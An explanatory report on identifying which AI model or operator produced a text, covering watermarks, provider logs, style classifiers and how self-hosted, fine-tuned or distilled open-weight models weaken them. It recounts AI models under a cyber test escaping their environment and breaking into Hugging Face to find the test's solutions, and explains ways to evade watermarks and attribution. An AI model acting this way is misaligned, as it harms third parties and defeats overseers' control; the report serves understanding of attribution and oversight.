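# Open-weight and self-hosted AI models and the limits of attribution from outputs

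## How outputs are attributed to an AI model

Output-based attribution means identifying the AI model behind a text, a program or an operation from its output, with or without records from the company that ran it. Editors and teachers attempt it with stories and essays, and investigators attempt it when AI is used in a fraud, a propaganda campaign or a network break-in. The evidence comes from company records, hidden statistical marks in the text and the text's style. Models that anyone can download and run privately put all of this evidence in doubt.

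People who ask where an output came from may want to know whether an AI produced it, which model did, or who the operator was, meaning the person, group or state that used the model. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others, and which one matters depends on the case. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from May 2026, when critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about it and was widely mocked for doing so. The accusation failed. Nobody needed to know which model might have written the story, and the supposed operator was the named author. In an anonymous cyberattack, by contrast, the aim is to identify the operator, and the attackers' use of AI may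 be obvious and of little interest.

### Provider logs

Most people use large AI models over the internet, which run on a company's computers. The company can keep provider logs, which are records of accounts, prompts and outputs. If a suspicious text matches a logged output, the match establishes that an AI wrote the text, which model it was, and which account was used. The account may be under a false name, but a payment or internet address can still help trace the user.

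Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a systematic approach in which providers keep a growing record of every text their models generate and check doubtful texts against it. They object that this requires scale and coordination, and that someone has to store every conversation. An investigator with an anonymous text also has to know which company to ask, and so often needs other evidence before the records are useful.

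### How a model picks words, and how a watermark uses the choice

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 or more. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Separate software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" and will almost never be "sugary". The software uses a random number to choose between the two likely words.

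A generation-time watermark is a statistical pattern that the software that draws tokens adds to the text without changing the model. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that is easiest to check by hand. Before each draw, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, recomputes the probabilities and draws as usual. It makes a new split for each token, so a word that is green in one place may be red a line later, and readers don't notice the pattern.

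The bonus has more effect when there are many plausible next tokens. A bonus of 2, one of the settings in the paper, multiplies each green token's weight relative to each red one by about 7.4. If a quarter of the vocabulary were green and every token were equally likely without the bonus, adding it would raise the share of green tokens from 25% to about 71%. But if the last word was "Barack", the next is "Obama" whether that token is green or red.

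Anyone who has the key can later rebuild every split and count the green tokens. The model is not needed for this. For a text of $T$ tokens, with a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary green and $G$ green tokens observed, the score is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In a 200-word text, counting each word as one token and with a quarter of the vocabulary green, chance alone would give an average of 200 × 0.25 = 50 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If the text has 90 green words, its score is (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

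Suppose the same model writes on the same subject, but the software draws its words without the key. An investigator can still compute the splits, but the choice of words no longer depends on them. Each word has a one-in-four chance of being green, so the count comes out near 50 and the score near zero. For example, 53 green words give a score of 0.5, and 46 give −0.7. Human prose and the output of a model marked with somebody else's key also score near zero. The test detects only the use of one key, so it cannot detect text drawn without that key, however capable or distinctive the model is.

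Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. Otherwise, if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name thirty times would gain thirty green tokens even without a watermark.

The mark survives moderate editing. In their example, half the vocabulary is green and a marked text has 1,000 tokens, all green. An editor who knows the key and changes 200 tokens as damagingly as possible can turn at most 400 red, since each change also disturbs the split for the next token. The z-score is still about 6.3. Predictable text is harder to mark. A standard line of computer code that adds up a list of numbers has more or less one correct form, which human programmers and models both produce, so it leaves no room for a pattern.

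### Error rates

Every such test needs a threshold, which determines both the true-positive rate (the share of marked texts that the detector catches) and the false-positive rate (the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly flags). Raising the threshold lowers both. In the 200-word example, a detector that flags anything with about 65 green words or more will wrongly flag roughly 1% of unmarked texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer a threshold score of 4, which here means 75 green words, and put its false-positive rate at 3 in 100,000. In their trial, with 200-token passages and half the vocabulary green, the same threshold score caught 98.4% of marked texts. Most of the misses were predictable passages, typically text the model had memorised.

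Researchers often compare watermarks by their true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is convenient for comparison but a poor standard for accusing anyone. If an editor screens 10,000 texts, 100 of them watermarked, a detector that catches 95% of marked texts at that rate will flag 95 marked texts and 99 unmarked ones, so a flag is wrong more often than right. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* also concludes that even a 1% rate is unlikely to be good enough for uses such as education or spam detection. At a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, most batches of this size would have no false flags.

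### SynthID-Text and the Claude watermark

The green list distorts the model's probabilities a little, since it favours some words over others. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, avoids most of that distortion. The software makes a seed from the secret key and the last four tokens, and the seed assigns every token in the vocabulary a string of random zeros and ones. The software then chooses the next token by a knockout tournament. In a small version, it draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities (the same token may appear several times) and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher first digit wins each pairing, with ties settled at random. The second and third rounds compare the second and third digits, and the final winner becomes the next token. Winners tend to have more ones than chance would give them. A detector with the key averages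 the digits over the whole text, and the average is around one half for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text.

With two candidates in each match, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible seeds. Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, some with it and some without. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within the range expected by chance. A version with 30 rounds slowed one model's text generation by 0.57%.

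The limits resemble those of the green list. Short texts carry little evidence, and predictable ones carry less. Dathathri and colleagues add that the choice of next word tends to be less random in larger or more advanced models, so the signal per word may weaken as models improve. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) says that a thorough rewrite or a translation with another tool can greatly reduce the detector's confidence, and that the technique "isn’t built to directly stop motivated adversaries".

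Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text for Claude in August 2026, to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Checking a text with the key shows only how likely it is that Claude had a part in it. A positive result does not distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and a text that Claude translated carries the mark throughout, since Claude chose every word of the translation. A negative result does not show that a human wrote the text, and it cannot reveal another company's model, which would have a different key or method. Anthropic also says that detection works poorly on short passages, factual statements and lightly proofread text, in which nearly all the words are the human author's. In code, the software leaves the mark off wherever a different token would break the program, so any signal is mostly in places like the programmer's comments. This makes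 the mark particularly unreliable for investigating AI-written malware, because an attacker can delete comments without affecting the program.

The mark's pattern and key contain no information about the person, the organisation or the conversation, so even a perfect detection doesn't identify the operator. To find out who the operator is, an investigator has to ask Anthropic for logs.

Marking has rolled out quickly since August, while detection has been slow. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks on nineteen models, from the newest back to Claude Opus 3. According to the page, supported models also mark their text when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. An earlier version listed fewer of the older models and gave 10 November as the completion date for Amazon's service. On six older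 models, the mark may still fail when a developer changes sampling settings such as "temperature", which controls how readily the software picks unlikely words. This points to a larger weakness, because anyone who controls how a model samples words also controls whether its text is marked.

Detection is still in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools, some European civil society groups and certain businesses can apply for access, but the general public cannot. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose 2022 proposal began this family of watermarks, said he was glad the law had passed but disappointed that the public had no effective tools to go with it. It is also unclear how much weight to give a positive result, because Anthropic had released no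 false-positive or false-negative rates when The Next Web (2026) reviewed the scheme in August.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed more cautiously. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and says researchers will get access to the detector first. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company is marking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex within the EU, and that the mark is optional for developers who build on its models. A text from an OpenAI model may therefore carry no mark, for example because someone generated it outside the EU.

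### The recognisable habits of a model

Without logs or a key, an investigator has only the text. Models repeat certain patterns of phrasing, structure and punctuation, and software can learn to recognize them. Until recently this required a classifier trained for the purpose, but Desai and colleagues found that the leading general-purpose models now do as well when simply prompted. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts, matching the commercial detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Mixed authorship is harder to detect. When a model had written or reworked the prose from a person's ideas, the best system they tested classified the prose correctly about 81% of the time.

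They then asked five models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories, without giving them a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its explanations, and those of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, describe house styles: OpenAI's models hedge and drop the serial comma, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini's news stories give invented people the same few names. For the other eight laboratories, most of which release models for download, the best detector was right 35% of the time. Identifying the exact model was much harder. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, but for 64% of texts by three models that had been public for much longer.

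The strongest detectors wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues link this to distillation, in which training one model on another's outputs transfers behaviour but not weights. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. An investigator who relied on style could therefore name the wrong company with some confidence.

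A purpose-built method may do better on unfamiliar models. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns how each family of models generates text, then picks the family most likely to have produced a given text. When the texts came from both new subject areas and new model versions, the system was right 74% of the time, 9 percentage points above the best rival. It also identified the known teacher of every distilled model tested. These results are useful to a company that suspects copying, but they are still weak evidence against an operator because the system assigned about one text in four to the wrong family.

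The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark by accident. People pick up phrases from what they read, much of which now comes from models. Investigators can calculate the chance of error for a watermark score, but they have to estimate the error rate of a style judgement from experiments on other texts, which may not resemble the one in dispute.

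### Open weights and the question in dispute

These attribution methods work best when a company runs the model. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and used to turn a prompt into probabilities for the next token. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Self-hosting means running a model on hardware the user controls, whether owned or rented, so that no model provider sees the prompts or outputs. The user also runs the software that samples each token from those probabilities.

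Users can change the weights as well. They start from a base model, the earlier model from which they make their own version, and have several common tools:

- Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights and its behaviour. A hobbyist might fine-tune a general model on legal documents, or on one novelist's prose.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more related models into one, with no further training.
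- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits smaller hardware.

Editing open-weight models is common, and most of it has nothing to do with evasion. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) cites almost 200,000 edited models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads. Distillation goes further than editing because it can produce a new model that shares no weights with the old one.

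The dispute is over how well output-based attribution would still work once capable open-weight models are in circulation, and how far states could then rely on it in international agreements on the use of AI. Some argue that it would no longer work, because an operator who self-hosts a model leaves no provider logs, can switch off any watermark applied during generation, and can retrain the model to remove its characteristic patterns. Some researchers hope to preserve attribution by altering the weights before release so that ordinary use of the model produces a watermark. Others argue that governments can require developers and deployers to mark AI output, whoever runs the model. Others would use evidence besides outputs, either by proving which model a copy on a seized computer was derived from or by tracing downloads, rented machines and servers. A final argument is that open-weight models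 take time to match closed ones, a delay known as the capability lag, and that during this time operators who want the strongest models must go through companies that keep logs.

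## The view that self-hosting removes logs and enforced watermarks

Provider logs and generation-time watermarks both depend on a company controlling the user's access to the model. On this view, neither is created when operators self-host, so they don't have to defeat either, and better record-keeping and detectors would not help.

### One request in three arrangements

Suppose an operator wants twenty short comments praising a think tank, to post under invented names.

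If the operator uses the developer's own service, such as ChatGPT, the prompt goes to the company's servers, which run the model and send back the comments. The company can log the whole exchange under the user's account. It also decides whether the comments carry a watermark, because the user cannot replace the software that picks the words. An investigator who finds one of the comments online can ask the company to search for it, and a court with jurisdiction over the company can order it to hand over what it has. Some companies also search without being asked. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that looks for suspicious activity on Claude, reviews what the user was doing, tries to identify who is behind it and bans the accounts.

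The operator could instead send the same prompt to a hosting company that runs open-weight models. The model's developer then sees neither the prompt nor the output, but the host can keep the same records that a developer could. Because the host controls the sampling software, it could also add a watermark, but only with a key that it holds, and a competitor could offer the same model unmarked. Sometimes a second company forwards the request to the host, and each may hold part of the record. It is also harder to know which company to ask, because even solid proof that a comment came from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, would leave every company that hosts Qwen as a possible source.

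Finally, the operator could download the weights and run the model at home. The prompt and the comments never leave the computer. The operator's own software samples the words, and the only record is what that software writes to a disk the operator can erase. If the operator rents the computer, the rental company knows who pays for it but would not normally see what the model writes. The developer may know that somebody downloaded the model but can do little with that knowledge. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, an essay from a nonprofit that works on control over data, points out that a company offering a hosted model can monitor use and withdraw access, but loses both powers when it publishes the weights, since it cannot recall the copies.

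Self-hosting also reverses the order of an investigation. When a provider hosts the model, an investigator can trace a text to an account and then work towards a person. With a self-hosted model, the investigator has to find the person or the computer first, perhaps through the servers and domains that the operation used. The computer's disk may then show which model wrote the text.

### Why the user can leave out the watermark

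Gloaguen and colleagues write a generation-time watermark as a function applied to the model's probabilities. A model with weights $\theta$ gives the next token the probabilities $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The function $f$ adjusts them with a secret key $\xi$ before the software draws the token $x_t$:

$$\text{marked: } x_t \sim f\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\, \xi\big) \qquad\qquad \text{unmarked: } x_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})$$

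Customers of a closed service receive only tokens drawn in the first way. People who have the weights can compute $p_\theta$ and draw from it directly. Neither $f$ nor the key is part of the weights, so the model works the same without them.

Suppose only two words are plausible, one with a probability of 60% and the other with 40%, and the second is on the green list. A provider's software adds a bonus of 2, which raises the second word's probability to about 83%. On the user's own machine the probabilities stay at 60% and 40%, so no surplus of green words builds up.

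Leaving out the watermark doesn't reduce the quality of the text, since 60 to 40 is what the model computed in the first place. Removing a watermark from finished text, by contrast, means rewriting it, which may make it worse. Even a hobbyist with no intent to evade detection will get unmarked text from an ordinary program for running models, unless the program's makers chose to include a watermark.

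A developer could release marking software with the weights and switch it on by default. This would mark the text of people who never change the settings, which may be most people, but anyone could avoid it by running the same weights with another program. The key would also have to be included with the software, and anyone who extracted it could mark text from other sources so that it passed as the model's. An open-weight developer can therefore offer a generation-time mark but cannot require it, which is why the view is limited to *enforced* watermarks. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that a mark for an open-weight model has to be in the weights themselves, so that sampling directly from $p_\theta$ produces it.

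### Operations that provider records exposed

Recent cases show how much an operator reveals to a company by using its service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI found the resulting posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram.

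The finished comments could not have revealed that instruction, because it was in the prompt. OpenAI could also tell from its records that its models had not written the articles on the institute's website. Of 36 that it checked, 34 were copies of work already on the internet, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Others seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language, including one that called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". Someone with only the posts and the website would have struggled to tell which parts came from ChatGPT.

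The logs were less conclusive about the operator. The users reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and OpenAI said only that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". It could not determine how the accounts were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

Logs can also expose a project before it produces anything outsiders could find. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform aimed at people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic detected the project before the platform went into operation.

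But a company that catches a user misusing its model may only push that user to do the work elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

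### LameHug and PromptLock

Two pieces of malware from 2025 used open-weight models, one through a host and the other on a machine that the operator could control.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported LameHug, malware sent to government officials as an email attachment. Once opened, it sent fixed written instructions to a Qwen model and ran the commands the model returned, which collected documents and information about the computer. CERT-UA found that the requests went through a service run by Hugging Face, the model-sharing site (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

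The malware contained the model's name, so nobody had to infer it from the output. AI Incident Database's *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (2025), a copy of an analysis by the security company Cato Networks, adds that the file also contained the instructions, lightly disguised, and that the attackers used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens (login credentials, not units of text). The web address in the malware also shows that Hugging Face passed the requests on to a second company, Hyperbolic. Both companies could therefore record which accounts sent the requests and when.

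Cato's analysis does not use any such records. CERT-UA linked LameHug to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence, with only moderate confidence. MITRE's catalogue of attack methods lists APT28 as a user of LameHug without that qualification. Cato thought the campaign was a trial run, partly because the attackers had made so little effort to hide their use of AI. They left the model's name in the file, which more careful attackers might not have done.

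A month later, the security company ESET (2025) reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. ESET found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. According to The Hacker News (2025), ESET explained that an attacker could connect the victim's network to a separate server running the model. An attack of this kind would leave nothing in OpenAI's logs.

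ESET could name the model from the samples, but it learned who had written PromptLock only when the authors got in touch. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* identifies them as doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues, who built it as a research prototype. ESET never saw PromptLock in a real attack, so it is evidence of what self-hosting allows but not of how often criminals use self-hosted models.

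*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for choosing open-weight models that closely match this view. Cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and respond by revoking keys or suspending accounts. With an open model, anyone who has ordinary hardware can repeat the attack without relying on another company. The researchers did not need to trick the models into cooperating, because each request covered one small task and looked legitimate by itself, though the models still refused a few.

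In both cases, investigators could read the model's name because the malware called the model at runtime. If an attacker has a model write the code beforehand, the victim receives only the code.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's network. The company had unusually good evidence of what the intruder had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company's AI agents analysed in hours. The log did not reveal which model was responsible, and Hugging Face could not say whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

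Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the material because it was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, so none of the attack data or the credentials in it left the company. This privacy is a good reason for a victim to self-host, and an attacker who self-hosted would get it too.

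The intruder turned out to be a pair of OpenAI models that the company had been testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI's later technical report attributes most of the activity to the unreleased model, an internal research prototype.

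The same report explains how the two companies traced the break-in to OpenAI's models. On 17 July OpenAI, not yet knowing that its models were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its internal systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the models had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker while asking for help with the clean-up.

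Settling the matter required records from both companies. Hugging Face's records showed what had happened on its network, and OpenAI's showed which models had done it. Watermarks and quirks of style played no part in the published account.

The case supports the view in one respect, since the victim could not name the model from 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's records later identified it, but this does not count against the view, because OpenAI was both the developer and the operator and ran the model on systems it controlled. No independent provider held logs that Hugging Face or the police could have demanded. The model was identified because OpenAI investigated, called Hugging Face and published the result. A hostile operator could have held the same records and kept quiet. The problem therefore extends beyond open-weight models, since any laboratory or government that runs its own closed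 model can keep its logs private in the same way.

### How much use leaves a record

Many users of open-weight models don't host them themselves. Vercel's *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs* reports that open-weight models accounted for 36% of the tokens that passed through the company's "gateway" in July 2026, up from 11% in April. The gateway forwards software developers' requests to whichever model they choose. All of the open-weight traffic went to outside companies that run the models, so both Vercel and those companies could have recorded it.

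Cost helps explain this. Vercel estimates that a business must process more than 50 million tokens a day before running an open-weight model on its own reserved hardware costs less than paying a host. An influence operation posting a thousand 50-token comments a day would generate a thousandth of that. On price alone, even covert operators should often prefer a host, and LameHug's operators used one.

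These figures call for caution. Vercel sells access to hosted models and gains when customers decide against self-hosting. A share of tokens is also different from a share of users, and only about one in eight of the enterprise teams on its gateway runs an open-weight model in production. More importantly, the 36% can't be compared with a figure for self-hosting, because self-hosted requests never reach the gateway. Download counts don't show how much people use a model. The 200 million downloads of edited models that Gloaguen and colleagues cite could include some that people tried for an afternoon and others that have run every day since. Self-hosted use is hard to measure and to attribute because no company sees it.

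The cost estimate also assumes a buyer who cares mainly about price. An operator with something to hide may be willing to pay for secrecy, and a small model may run on a computer the operator already owns.

Even hosted use may leave a poor record. Vercel says its gateway logs the tokens, speed and cost of each request. Such a log could show that an account used a certain model at a certain time, but an investigator would need the text itself to match a request to a post. Companies that run closed models may delete prompts after a fixed period or agree with business customers not to store them. The account may also belong to someone other than the person who used the model. Raz and colleagues warn that malware could steal the keys customers use to pay for commercial models, in which case the provider's logs would identify the victim.

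Keeping records does not guarantee that anyone will understand them in time. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's staff to notice unusual network activity by models taking the same cybersecurity test. They traced it to the test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

The known cases are a poor guide to how common each arrangement is, since a company can report only what it sees on its own service. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat report on operations that had used Claude, some by suspected state groups. According to CyberScoop, the report covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic presents the cases as notable rather than typical misuse. The report cannot show how many similar operations ran on other models. Very few fully autonomous attacks are known, and in July Fortune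 (2026) described the Hugging Face intrusion as among the first on record.

Self-hosted use sometimes comes to light because the people involved also use hosted models or are careless with their own files. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which users had ChatGPT polish work reports about how the operation tried to stay hidden. The Chinese status reports from February described a campaign against critics of the government that involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI had no logs from those models and knew of them only because someone had asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

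## Whether a modified model can be recognised from its text

Operators who self-host leave no provider logs and no enforced watermark, but the text they publish may still show the model's habits. The third claim against attribution is that operators can fine-tune these habits away, so that the text no longer resembles the base model's. An investigator who has only a campaign's posts, and not the computer that generated them, cannot use methods such as *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), which test a model's ancestry by asking it chosen questions.

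### How a classifier learns a model's habits

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 answers from each. They used 10,000 to train a classifier and kept 1,000 to test it. The classifier was built on an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. A final layer turns those numbers into a score $s_k$ for each of the $N$ candidates, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

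$$P(\text{model } k \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

Training adjusts the classifier to raise the probability it assigns to the correct model for each labelled answer, without anyone specifying which habits to look for. It named the right chatbot for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% for guessing. A second classifier, trained on answers from four small open-weight models, was right 96.3% of the time.

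To locate the signal, Sun and colleagues altered the text and trained new classifiers on the result. With the words in random order, accuracy was still 88.9%, so most of the signal lies in which words a model uses. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". When the researchers kept only headings, lists, bold type and similar formatting, and replaced everything else with "xxx", accuracy was 73.1%.

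Self-hosting lets an operator change how the model samples words, but this does little to hide which model wrote the text. When Sun and colleagues had one Llama model write with different sampling methods, a classifier distinguished any two methods with at most 59.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Raising the temperature still cut the accuracy of Ko and colleagues' system from 99.8% to 89.7% on a benchmark of seven open-weight models.

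Code also shows the habits of the model that wrote it. According to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), Bisztray and colleagues identified which of five models had written a piece of code with 95.4% accuracy. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) reports reliable results for four models across four programming languages. In all these tests, the classifier had trained on text or code from every model it might have to identify.

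### Short, edited and unfamiliar texts

Accuracy falls when the text is more like what an investigator would have. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, each from a different family, and matched 81.4% of unaltered answers to the model that wrote them. Accuracy fell to 71.9% after another model paraphrased the answers, and to 55.9% when the researchers also trimmed the ends and removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters. Many social media comments are no longer than 50 words. With only that much text, altered in the same way, accuracy was between 22% and 27%, against 12.5% for guessing, though it was higher for unaltered excerpts.

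How reliably a model can be identified depends on the kind of writing as well as its length. When Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier on a new set of prompts, it identified the source of 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice but only 35.9% of rewritten texts. A model has few choices to make when it rewrites someone else's article, and predictable text is hard to watermark for the same reason. Accuracy also falls when the language changes. A classifier trained on English answers was right 39.0% of the time on Chinese answers and 34.8% of the time on Persian ones.

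Classifiers also perform worse on newer releases of the models they were trained on. Ko and colleagues trained classifiers on an old version of each of five model families and tested them on three later versions. The score of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72.0%, and that of Ko and colleagues' own system fell from 99.7% to 84.3%. Many of the errors followed the same pattern. The system assigned about a third of the newer Gemini texts to Claude.

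That pattern limits how much an investigator gains by collecting more posts. Suppose a classifier is right 60% of the time when choosing between two models, and its errors are independent. A majority vote over 101 posts from one model would be right about 98% of the time. But if the classifier tends to mistake that model for another, more posts make the wrong answer look more certain.

### When the true source is not a candidate

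The classifier's probabilities add up to one across the candidate models, so if the real source is not among them, the classifier still assigns all the probability to models that did not write the text. Sun and colleagues measured the effect by leaving one model at a time out of training. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. An investigator who saw that result for a campaign's posts would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

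One remedy is to let the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, tested this on books averaging 49,000 words, written by ten models. They scored the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed attributions. When every model was known and there were plenty of training books, the four strongest existing methods scored between 0.94 and 0.96. The same methods scored between 0.28 and 0.49 when the researchers withheld one model at a time, so that the right response to its books was to name no model.

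Shetty and colleagues' own method does somewhat better. It uses a small separate language model to measure how uncertain each next word is, and records how that uncertainty changes from word to word. One version scored 0.58 on the hidden models, but they say that adapting the method to texts under 10,000 tokens is an open problem. A campaign might produce that much text in total, but the investigator would first have to know which posts came from the same model.

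When a text comes from a self-hosted model, that model is usually missing from the set of candidates an investigator can compare it with. An investigator can collect samples from every well-known model but not from a version that somebody fine-tuned at home and never published. The best hope is that the private version still writes enough like its base model for the investigator to recognise the base.

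### What fine-tuning does to a model's style

Light fine-tuning on a narrow subject may barely change a model's style. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on 1,200 mathematics problems at a time, using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small addition to the weights. They applied the addition at strengths from 5% to 100% and had each version answer general prompts. On average, classifiers could tell the fine-tuned Llama from the original 58% to 60% of the time, depending on which features of the text they used, and the fine-tuned Qwen from its original 68% to 70% of the time.

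These scores are poor, since guessing would give 50%. That helps the investigator, because if a classifier trained on both versions can hardly separate them, the modified model still writes much like its base. However, the averages include very weak versions, and the gap widened as the strength increased.

Training on another model's writing has a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues took base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had not yet been trained to chat, and fine-tuned both on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained one copy of a base Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell these two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

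In these experiments, style came mainly from the fine-tuning data and only slightly from the original weights. The raw models had no chat style before fine-tuning, so the results don't show how easily fine-tuning replaces an established one. Still, the third claim looks right for operators who fine-tune a model to disguise it, and mostly wrong for a hobbyist who teaches a model some mathematics.

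### Models that write like somebody else's

The same process can point an investigator to the wrong company. Ko and colleagues trained a version of their system on GPT, Claude and Gemini texts only, then gave it texts from six published models that other developers had distilled from those families. It attributed most of each model's texts to the teacher:

| Base model | Teacher | Attributed to GPT | Attributed to Claude | Attributed to Gemini |
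|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT | 87.3% | 11.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude | 23.0% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini | 13.4% | 10.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% |

The test included Qwen3-8B with two different teachers, and the system gave a different answer for each. The system could not have answered "Qwen" or "Llama" because neither was a candidate. The test therefore shows which of three families the texts most resembled, but not whether a classifier with Qwen among its candidates would have recognised the base model.

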